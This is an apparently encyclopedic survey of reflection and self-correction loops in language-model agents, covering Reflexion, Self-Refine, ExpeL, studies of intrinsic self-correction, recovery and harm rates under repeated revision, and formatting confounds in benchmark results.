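# Self-correction and self-reinforcement of errors in AI agents that review their own work

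## What a reflection loop is

A reflection loop is a cycle in which a model produces work, reviews it and revises it, once or many times. AI agents built on language models often work this way, and some also keep written notes from their reviews to consult in later tasks. Developers add reflection loops to catch mistakes. A loop can also preserve a mistake, because the same model usually does both the work and the review, and the review's conclusions become part of what the model reads next.

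In the AI Village, a public experiment in which language models operate computers for months, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to click a chat icon that was not on its toolbar and opened the calculator instead. Kozobarich and Horwitz, two outside observers, relate in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that the event was recorded as the "chat-to-calculator bug". Such bug reports stayed in the agent's memory, a set of notes kept from one day to the next, so it could start a new day assuming its tools were broken. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the usual cause was the agent's own misclicks.

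### How an agent comes to read its own output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens x₁ to xₗ₋₁, it computes a probability p(xₗ | x₁, …, xₗ₋₁) for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model's input therefore includes its own output from the second token of an answer onwards, so an error in line three of a calculation becomes part of the input for line four.

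An agent is a language model that a program has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, so that some of its output takes effect as actions. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) describes a single step as drawing an action aₜ from π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where π is the model, I is its fixed instruction, oₜ is the latest observation (such as a web page or an error message) and mₜ is whatever the agent has fetched from memory. The model's context is all the text it is given at that step. A trajectory is the record of observations and actions during one task. Agents commonly keep the recent part of the trajectory in the context too, because the model retains nothing between calls.

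*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) compares an agent's context to working memory, which has limited room. Once the history outgrows the context, the agent must drop old material, summarise it, or write it to an outside store and read it back later. An agent's reflective memory is the notes in which it stores its own diagnoses and lessons. AI Digest's status page *Gemini 2.5 Pro* showed an example in late November 2026. The notes gave the agent's name, current goal and main collaborators, then recorded four failed code submissions in a row, which the agent attributed to its own early overconfidence. Because an agent's decisions determine what it writes down and the notes then shape its later decisions, as Du points out, one bad entry can affect many steps.

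### Three loops and the gains first reported for them

The shortest reflection loop revises a single answer. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model drafts an answer to a task, writes feedback on the draft, and then uses the task, draft and feedback to write a new version. The feedback and revision steps can be repeated. No new information enters at any stage, and no lesson carries over to the next task. Madaan and colleagues reported that the method improved on direct generation with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 5 to 40 percentage points. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that such methods rest on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

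Reflexion places the review between attempts at the same task. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, gave the loop three components:

1. An Actor attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
2. An Evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, often just success or failure.
3. A Self-Reflection model receives the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short post-mortem in plain language.

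The agent stores the post-mortem in memory, the task restarts, and the Actor tries again with the post-mortem in its context. This continues until the Evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of trials. Memory usually holds one to three post-mortems, a limit Shinn and colleagues set because the models of the time had small context windows. The model's parameters never change, so all the agent learns is contained in these few sentences of text.

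In one of their examples, the agent's note helped even though its diagnosis was probably wrong. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp in ALFWorld, a set of simulated households that the agent explores through text commands. The agent picked up a mug from desk 1, where a lamp also stood. It then went to desk 2, where there was no lamp, tried twice to switch one on, and failed. In its post-mortem, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. It had again picked up the mug first, so the order can hardly have caused the earlier failure. The useful part of the note was the lamp's location.

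Shinn and colleagues reported large gains from Reflexion on three benchmarks. On HumanEval, a collection of short Python programming problems, it solved 91.0%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On ALFWorld, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over twelve consecutive trials, 22 percentage points more than strong baselines. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the gain was 20 points. But Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone on MBPP, another set of Python problems, scoring 77.1% against 80.1%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

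The third loop carries lessons to new tasks, whereas a Reflexion note only helps with further attempts at the same task. In *ExpeL*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) first let an agent practise on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it failed, and kept every trajectory. They then showed GPT-4 either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a batch of successes from different tasks, and asked it to maintain a list of general rules. GPT-4 could add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down. Each new rule starts with a count of two. Edits and upvotes raise the count, downvotes lower it, and the rule is deleted if the count reaches zero. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list and the successful trajectories from the most similar training tasks, and has a single attempt.

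Zhao and colleagues compared this agent with ReAct, a standard design that alternates written reasoning with actions and keeps no lessons. The agent succeeded on 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40% for ReAct, and on 39% of HotpotQA tasks, compared with 28%. Rules from HotpotQA, once GPT-4 had adapted them, also raised success on a separate fact-checking benchmark from 63% to 70%. But when the researchers fed the agent's raw post-mortems into the rule-writing step, the HotpotQA score fell to 29%, close to ReAct's 28%. They suggest that some of the post-mortems contained invented claims, which misled the model that wrote the rules. Later work on Reflexion's notes examined this possible weakness directly.

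All three designs date from 2023 and are still in use, though the models they ran on are long out of date. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for instance, describes a Reflexion agent for household devices with the same components and a memory of at most three notes.

### Whether the loop learns that it failed

In Reflexion, the agent writes a post-mortem after a signal that something went wrong, and the source of that signal varies by experiment. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues compared each answer with the answer key, which provides an oracle label, a correct verdict that is unavailable in real use. On ALFWorld, the environment signals when a task is complete, and a simple rule calls for reflection if the agent repeats an action with the same result for more than three cycles or takes more than 30 actions. For programming, the model writes up to six tests and an interpreter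 runs them, so the results come from outside the model even though the tests do not.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision in which a model relies only on its own capabilities, without external signals. An external signal is any information about the work that comes from outside the model's own judgement, such as a failed test, a proof checker's verdict or a person's correction. In their experiments, they typically told the model that its answer might be correct or incorrect and asked it to look for serious problems, so the model had to decide for itself whether anything needed fixing.

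Whether the loop has an answer key affects right answers as well as wrong ones. If a key decides which answers go back for revision, right answers never go back, so the loop cannot spoil them. An agent without the key has to review everything and may change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues traced the reasoning gains of Reflexion and a similar method to such keys, called oracle labels, and they object to using the word "self-correction" for both situations. Much of the disagreement in the literature comes from this double use. The survey by Kamoi and colleagues classes Reflexion's HotpotQA experiments under oracle feedback, its games and programming experiments under external tools, and Self-Refine under intrinsic self-correction. Citing Reflexion's 91% as proof that models can correct themselves unaided therefore misreads the experiment.

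Shinn and colleagues tested the loop on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust, removing one part at a time.

| Version of the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and written reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing and made the program worse. Tests alone did not help either, because the agent had to describe the failure in words before it could use it. The sample was small, with only fifty problems, so a gap of eight points is four programs. Still, the poor result on MBPP also fits the explanation that the agent needs reliable tests to judge its program. Programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on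 HumanEval, so the loop stopped early on bad code.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

A reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake, and correct it. A model can be better at one of these than another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gave models step-by-step reasoning and asked them to find the mistake. The models generally struggled, even in clear-cut cases. They were better at correcting mistakes, and their performance improved on all five reasoning tasks when the researchers told them where the mistake was.

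*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures the three abilities separately. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%, yet both corrected a larger share of their errors without help than a stronger DeepSeek model did, so a low detection score does not by itself imply a low repair score. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes and their remaining mistakes are harder to correct. If that is right, improving a model may not by itself make its review more effective.

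The form of the work also affects how easily a model can locate its errors, because a long unbroken stretch of reasoning has no obvious parts to single out. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which the model writes its reasoning as separate thoughts, identifies the faulty one and tries a different path from there. With an oracle to indicate whether the answer was wrong, this gave a 20 to 40% improvement over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. It still produced a net gain without an oracle, which is evidence against the claim that unaided self-correction is always impossible.

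External signals can therefore differ in how much of the reviewer's job they do. A bare "fail" shows that there is an error and leaves the rest to the model, as with the mug and the lamp. A failed test that shows an input and the wrong output also helps locate the error. In intrinsic self-correction, the model has to do all three tasks itself.

### Two hypotheses about long runs

One view is that each review removes some errors, so an agent that reviews its work often enough stays close to the truth. Another is that review makes errors harder to remove, because the model approves its own mistakes or invents causes for them, then treats the result as established fact. The AI Village provides some evidence for both. Other agents needed only nine minutes to talk Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief that a hostile adversary was operating through its computer, and the correction was still in its notes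 a week later, but the agent went on to blame bugs instead.

In a short task it may hardly matter which view is right. Suppose an agent makes a fresh error once in ten steps, that review removes a fraction c of the standing errors at each step, and that each standing error gives rise to g new ones. The expected number of errors E then follows

Eₜ₊₁ = (1 − c + g)Eₜ + 0.1.

Suppose c exceeds g by 0.05 in one agent, g exceeds c by 0.05 in another, and both start with no errors. After ten steps they have about 0.8 and 1.3 errors, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment. After a hundred steps the first has levelled off at about 2 errors, while the second has 261. These numbers are only an illustration, because real agents will not have constant rates. But Huang and colleagues allowed their models at most two rounds of revision, and little can be learned from an experiment that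 short about an agent that works for a week.

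## When a second look raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Suppose a model answers N questions, then reviews each answer and keeps or changes it. Let RR be the number of answers that stay right, RW the number that go from right to wrong, WR the number that go from wrong to right, and WW the number that stay wrong. Accuracy is (RR + RW)/N before the review and (RR + WR)/N afterwards, so it changes by (WR − RW)/N.

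Two rates describe these switches. The recovery rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, WR/(WR + WW). The harm rate h is the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong, RW/(RR + RW). If A is the initial accuracy, revision has a fraction 1 − A of the answers to repair and a fraction A to spoil, which gives

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h.

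Revision raises accuracy only if r/h > A/(1 − A), where A is the model's accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and h is the share of right answers it spoils. This threshold rises steeply with accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 for a model that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. In the second case, spoiling one right answer in nineteen would cancel the benefit of repairing every wrong one.

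Scores from before and after revision aren't enough to calculate how often a model corrects wrong answers or how often it spoils right ones. For example, Huang and colleagues reported that unaided revision took GPT-4 from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Because only nine answers were wrong at the start, Reitich could work out that the model spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and corrected between zero and nine wrong ones, a recovery rate of anything from 0 to 100%.

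### One model, one round and many rounds

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts for Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes/no reading questions. In one revision, 2,762 answers stayed right, 159 went from right to wrong, 122 went from wrong to right and 227 stayed wrong. The recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) was 35.0% and the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong) was 5.4%, a ratio of 6.4. At its initial accuracy of 89.3%, the model needed a ratio of 8.4 to break even, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. A model with the same two rates and an initial accuracy of 50% would gain almost 15 percentage points.

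If both rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy follows

Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ(1 − h) + (1 − Aₜ)r.

Accuracy stops changing at A* = r/(r + h), and each round multiplies the remaining distance to A* by 1 − r − h. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, A* is about 87% and the multiplier is 0.6. Accuracy would fall from 89.3% to 88.2%, then to 87.5%, and settle within a few more rounds. The model starting at 50% would climb to the same 87%. The break-even condition is equivalent to A < A*, so revision helps a model below this level and hurts one above it.

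When an agent reviews its answers to separate questions, its accuracy levels off because a wrong answer to one question does not cause wrong answers to others. On a long task, one error can lead to others, so errors can multiply.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. The same group's earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced the split between keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones. In the 2025 paper, they estimated both rates from a single round of asking the question again, then used those rates to predict later rounds. The predictions closely matched five rounds of actual revision. The group also gave Llama3-8B ready-made first answers that set its starting accuracy at 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and its accuracy ended at the same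 level each time. They call that level an upper bound, but accuracy fell to it in the runs that started above it.

When an answer key picks which answers to send back for revision, right answers are never sent back. The rate at which right answers become wrong (h) is therefore zero, and the accuracy the loop approaches (A*) is 100%. If each round corrected 35% of the remaining wrong answers, about 12% of the original errors would be left after five rounds, even if the model had no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

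The assumption that rates stay constant across rounds is a simplification. Suppose each round of revision fixes 70% of the remaining errors on half of the questions a model got wrong, and none on the other half. The recovery rate is 35% in the first round but only 16% in the second, because most of the fixable errors are already gone. Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B, but they showed the model only its latest answer, while an agent often has all its earlier attempts in its context. They acknowledge that self-correction can be "much more complex than our theory". The 87% for Llama-3.1-70B is a projection from one round and assumes constant rates.

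### Revision in 29 open-weight models

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on BoolQ, GSM8K (1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Each model answered, then received the question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, with no outside information. Some results were missing, which left 82 combinations of model and task.

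Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Many changes were tiny, but some were very large. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, and Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing on BoolQ's yes/no questions would score about 50%, so Devstral's drop probably reflects unreadable outputs or systematic reversals rather than ordinary reading mistakes.

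Zhang gives the transition counts for six cases. The last column of the table is r/(r + h), the accuracy that further rounds would approach if the rates stayed constant.

| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) | Level approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
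| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 | 89% |

The two Llama models correct their wrong answers at the same rate, but the smaller one changes right answers to wrong ones three and a half times as often. Its accuracy still rises by 25.5 points while the larger model's falls, because more than four-fifths of its first answers were wrong. A model that reviews its work poorly can therefore gain a lot from revision if it starts with many errors.

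Zhang reports that only two pairs of raw output files were available for checking, both from GSM8K, and that the settings differed between models. In the first pair, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, with no switches, because the scoring procedure kept the first answer unless the model clearly asked for a change. In the second, Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong, but about half of its first attempts hit a token limit before the reasoning was complete. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on GSM8K appears in two sets of records, rising from 35.5% to 36.1% in one and falling from about 35.5% to 8.3% in the other. Zhang could not establish how the two were related. The tallies of 20, 10 and 9 are best read as evidence that revision often changes accuracy in either direction, not as precise frequencies. The study also leaves out commercial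 frontier models.

### The wording of the request

Zhang tested how the wording of a revision request affects accuracy, using five wordings and the same fixed set of first answers from 11 models on BoolQ. One was a neutral request to double-check, two pressed the model to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch. On average, accuracy fell under all five. The neutral wording lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

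Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, got a more encouraging result by changing the wording of the prompt. They model repeated revision as a two-state Markov process, in which an answer is either correct or incorrect and moves between the two with fixed probabilities. Their error correction rate is the recovery rate and their error introduction rate is the harm rate, so they reach the same break-even rule. When they told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first, its harm rate fell from 2% to 0%, and revision raised accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A harm rate of 2% cannot lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several. In another version of the paper, *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the two rates are indexed by round, so they can change.

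Across seven models and three datasets, Liu and Meng found that only models with a harm rate below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while the other four, including GPT-5, got worse. This threshold cannot hold in general, since accuracy rose in five of Zhang's six cases despite harm rates of 1.4% to 19.1%. It makes more sense for models that are already very accurate, because a model that starts at 95% accuracy with a harm rate of 0.5% must correct 9.5% of its wrong answers to break even.

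The verify-first instruction prevented damage but produced almost no improvement. Liu and Meng think real gains require a higher recovery rate, which plausibly has to come from training. They also tried using the model's stated confidence to halt harmful revision. This worked, but asking for the confidence alone lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Deciding when to revise

If some revisions help and others hurt, an agent would do better to revise selectively. Zhang trained a small classifier, called a gate, to predict from the first answer whether revision is worthwhile. Its inputs include the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the length of the output and whether the output contained a readable final answer. The gate has to predict more than whether the answer is wrong, because a wrong answer may well stay wrong after revision.

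Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the gate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.6 points higher with the gate than when it revised everything. On Corr2Cause, the gate left Qwen3-Coder-30B at its initial accuracy of 56.1%, losing the entire 27.6-point gain from revising everything.

Zhang then used a selection procedure to choose, for each combination of model and task, whether to keep every answer, revise every answer or use the gate. The chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the records do not show that every gate was tuned and tested on separate questions.

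A gate, or a simple rule based on break-even, uses rates measured on old tasks to predict results on new ones. Reitich tested such predictions on generated arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty. A model first solved each problem alone, then solved it again with another model's worked solution in its context. The same accounting applies here, although the outside solution means this is not intrinsic self-correction. Reitich estimated the two rates on two batches of 500 problems and predicted accuracy on a third.

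With Llama 3.2 supplying the solutions and Mistral answering, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix of difficulties stayed the same. When the test contained only one level of difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. An agent that moves from easy tasks to hard ones therefore can't rely on its old rates, and tasks outside a laboratory rarely come with difficulty labels. Reitich tried substitutes on GSM8K, such as question length or number of sentences, but they separated the problems only weakly.

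The rates also depend on what is in the context. Llama 3.2's score fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when its context included Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's score rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when its context included Llama 3.2's. In a programming experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when its context included only the task and the program, and 100 when the context also included material written by Mistral.

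Finally, Reitich checked whether the rates of two successive steps combine as the formula for repeated revision assumes. They did so fairly well on average within a batch of problems, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. Two wrong answers may have different histories, which may affect how likely each is to be corrected in the next step.

### Repairs to the format

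An automatic marker usually counts an answer as wrong if the model's output breaks off before the final number. If the revised output includes the correct number, the score goes up, even though the model may have had the right answer all along.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured this effect by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts. The first, which they call the content margin, is the change on questions where the marker could read both answers. The other two are the gain from answers that became readable and the loss from answers that became unreadable. The main experiment covered 29 combinations of model, task and prompt, with models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest apparent gain was 14.5 points, for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The content margin accounted for 0.7 of those points.

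Formatting problems can also make revision look harmful. In early runs by Chen and colleagues, the prompts contained a placeholder for the answer, which models sometimes copied literally, and the request to revise led models to write long solutions that ran out of tokens. Revision appeared to lower the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score on GSM8K by 6.8 points. After the team rewrote the prompts and raised the token limit, revision raised the score by 1.0 point. Nearly all of the loss had come from unreadable answers, so studies that find revision harmful need the same check for formatting problems as studies that find it useful.

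When revision makes an unreadable answer readable, it may also have changed the answer's content, and two further experiments address this. In the first, the researchers took outputs without a readable answer, appended "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model continue for up to 32 tokens. On GSM8K, this rescued 63.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's unreadable answers, compared with 19.2% for full revision. But on two multiple-choice tests, full revision rescued more, so it may have actually corrected some answers there.

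In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the model's original reasoning from before and after revision, but forced the model to end each text with a valid option letter or number. Where many first answers had been unreadable, this typically removed 71% of the difference between the total effect and the content margin. The gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. They leave open whether the rest comes from correction or from giving the model one more chance to answer.

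On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points from changes in content. The two smallest models often changed readable answers, and these changes lowered accuracy on net in five of six cases. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, gained 8 to 27.5 points in total but exactly zero from changes in content. However, between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so the readable ones may not be typical.

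Format repair could also explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K in Zhang's study. The initial score is suspiciously low, since Llama 3.2, from the same family, got 71.8% of 1,319 GSM8K problems right at the first attempt in Reitich's experiments. Zhang reports a limit of 256 tokens for the OLMo run. A similar limit on the Llama run would have cut off many worked solutions, but the revisions fit easily because the revision prompt for arithmetic asked only for a verdict and a final number. That prompt included the previous answer but, by Zhang's description, not the working behind it, so the model may have solved many problems afresh, in a form that could be scored.

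Other evidence suggests that revision does more than tidy the format. In the two runs that Zhang could check, only 18 and 2 of the 1,319 first answers were unreadable. This is not decisive, because a marker that looks for a final whole number may pick up an intermediate result from an unfinished solution and count it as a readable wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found a similar fault in their early multiple-choice runs. Revision also spoiled 19.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers, which is stronger evidence because tidying the format alone should not do that.

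Format repair probably accounts for some of the jump, but we can't tell how much from the published counts. Someone with the saved outputs could measure this by forcing a final number from each unfinished first solution, as Chen and colleagues did. Without that test, the 25.5-point gain is weak evidence that the model found and corrected mistakes in its reasoning.

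## Tests of models asked to correct themselves without help

From late 2023, researchers repeated experiments like those in Self-Refine and Reflexion, but without an answer key and with better prompts for the first attempt. Most of the gains first reported, which had suggested that a language model could improve its work just by rereading it, vanished. Those tests used models that are now several generations old. In tests from 2025 and 2026, self-correction produced large gains on some tasks and little or none on others.

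### The tests of 2023

Huang and colleagues chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported gains: GSM8K (arithmetic problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and 100 questions from HotpotQA. The model answered each question, criticised its answer and answered again. In one version of the test, an answer key was used to end this loop, while the other version had no answer key.

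| Model and questions | First answer | Revision with answer key | Two rounds without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, GPT-3.5 gained 14 points on CommonSenseQA, but random guessing would have produced most of that gain. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would correct half of the wrong answers in two tries, raising the score from 75.8% to about 88%.

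Without the key, GPT-3.5's score on the same questions fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options often look relevant, so a request for criticism pushes the model towards another one. The prompt's wording may have made this worse, because in their published examples it told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. They tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo, and after two rounds its score had fallen by between 0.5 and 3 points, or one to six questions out of 200. Meta's Llama-2 lost between 20 and 32 points under the same wordings, so the evidence that review does serious damage was much stronger for that model.

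Review also requires extra model calls, which a developer could use in other ways. One alternative is self-consistency, which has the model answer the same question several times and takes the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over three answers raised GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5%. A round of self-correction also takes three calls, and a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues also tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of the model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. Debate did beat a single attempt, so it would have looked successful if compared only with single attempts.

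Huang and colleagues' last objection was to the first prompt in one Self-Refine experiment. The model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt did not clearly tell it to include all of them. In the feedback step, the model had to identify the missing concepts, and the share included rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revising with Self-Refine lowered this to 75.1%.

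Kamoi and colleagues focused their 2024 survey on these flaws in experimental design. They argued that a fair test must start from the best response the model can give, because otherwise revision may only make up for a poor first prompt. By that standard, they found no study in which a prompted model successfully used its own feedback to correct itself on general tasks. They made exceptions for reliable external feedback, large-scale fine-tuning and a few tasks that suit self-correction unusually well.

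### Puzzles and plans

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found that GPT-4 was no better at checking graph colourings than at producing them. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can be hard, but checking one only means comparing the colours at both ends of every line, so one might expect review to work especially well on this task.

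Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to two more tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, the player plans moves to rearrange stacked blocks. All three tasks have many possible answers, so GPT-4 could not succeed by elimination as it might on a multiple-choice question. It had up to 15 rounds, with every earlier attempt and critique in its context.

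Self-review lowered performance in almost every domain, and more rounds lowered it further. The main cause was that GPT-4 too often rejected valid solutions. Scores rose substantially when a program checked the answers instead. Most of that gain remained when GPT-4 received no feedback and just answered the original prompt again until the program accepted an answer.

Both studies tested only GPT-4, and a later experiment on planning had the opposite outcome. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Its success rate rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with no outside check on its plans, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68% to 89.5%. On a hard delivery-planning task, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%.

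In one test of planning, the model checked its own plans using a prompt that listed the conditions for each action (for example, a block must have nothing on top of it before the hand can lift it). The model had to go through the actions in order, test the conditions and write down the new state each time, so it made a series of small checks instead of one overall judgement. If it found a fault, it planned again with the failed plan and the critique in its context. Taking a majority vote among five critiques brought the result on Blocksworld close to that of a loop with a perfect checker.

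The planning prompt also contained the rules, so the gain did not come from information missing at the first attempt. However, the model was instructed to track the state step by step only during the critique, and it might have produced better first plans with that instruction. In some Blocksworld runs, the critic also had a small amount of outside help from eight worked examples whose verdicts agreed with those of a planning program.

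Both the prompt and the models changed between GPT-4's failure and Gemini's success, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Google's smaller Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, did not improve on Blocksworld under the new method, so prompting alone was not enough.

### What CorrectBench measures

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods with a benchmark called CorrectBench. They concluded that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. The main results are averages over nine models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3, on seven sets of about 100 questions each. Two of the four intrinsic methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, did well. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and then revises.

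The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Self-Refine raised the average score from 18.6% to 40.7%, and Chain-of-Verification raised it to 37.4%. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so random guessing should score 25%. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, started at 7.5% and 9.9%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the grader could not parse many of the first answers. If so, much of the gain may come from corrected formatting.

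The methods also started from different prompts. The baseline prompt only told the model how to present its final answer, while Self-Refine began with nine worked examples. With a simple instruction to reason step by step, the model scored 92.0% on GSM8K, about the same as with Self-Refine (91.7%) and Chain-of-Verification (92.2%). On the mathematics sets AQuA and MATH, both methods beat step-by-step reasoning by 7 to 11 points. These gains are better evidence that revision helps than the GPQA result, although the prompts still differed.

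GPT-3.5's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. CorrectBench includes a method called RCI, with nearly the same critique prompts that Huang and colleagues used. In their experiment, one round of revision took GPT-3.5 from 75.9% to 75.1% on GSM8K. In CorrectBench, RCI appears to raise it from 79.1% to 93.5%. But RCI's first prompt includes the instruction to think step by step, and with that instruction alone GPT-3.5 scored 97.4%. Measured against this baseline, revision lowered the score by about four points. (On CommonSenseQA, RCI still came out five points ahead of step-by-step reasoning, so the two studies do disagree there.)

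Without external tools, Reflexion lost 10 to 19 points on five of six tasks. Tie and colleagues suggest that weaker models got stuck because the method was designed for use with tools.

They also counted how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and changed right ones to wrong ones under Chain-of-Verification. On HotpotQA, it corrected 52% of its wrong answers and changed 6.7% of its right ones to wrong ones, but its score rose by only 0.2 points because 88% of its first answers were already right. On GPQA, its score rose by 10.9 points from an initial 32%.

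CorrectBench does not compare these methods with voting, and its main results have no error bars. It still makes a reasonable case that some structured forms of review helped 2024 models with mathematics. The GPQA gains cannot be attributed to corrected reasoning until someone checks the results for unreadable answers.

### Tasks that gain from a second look

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked which tasks benefit from revision. They tested five models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, most of them released in 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered and then revised its answer, with a separate critique step in between for the two general reasoning tests.

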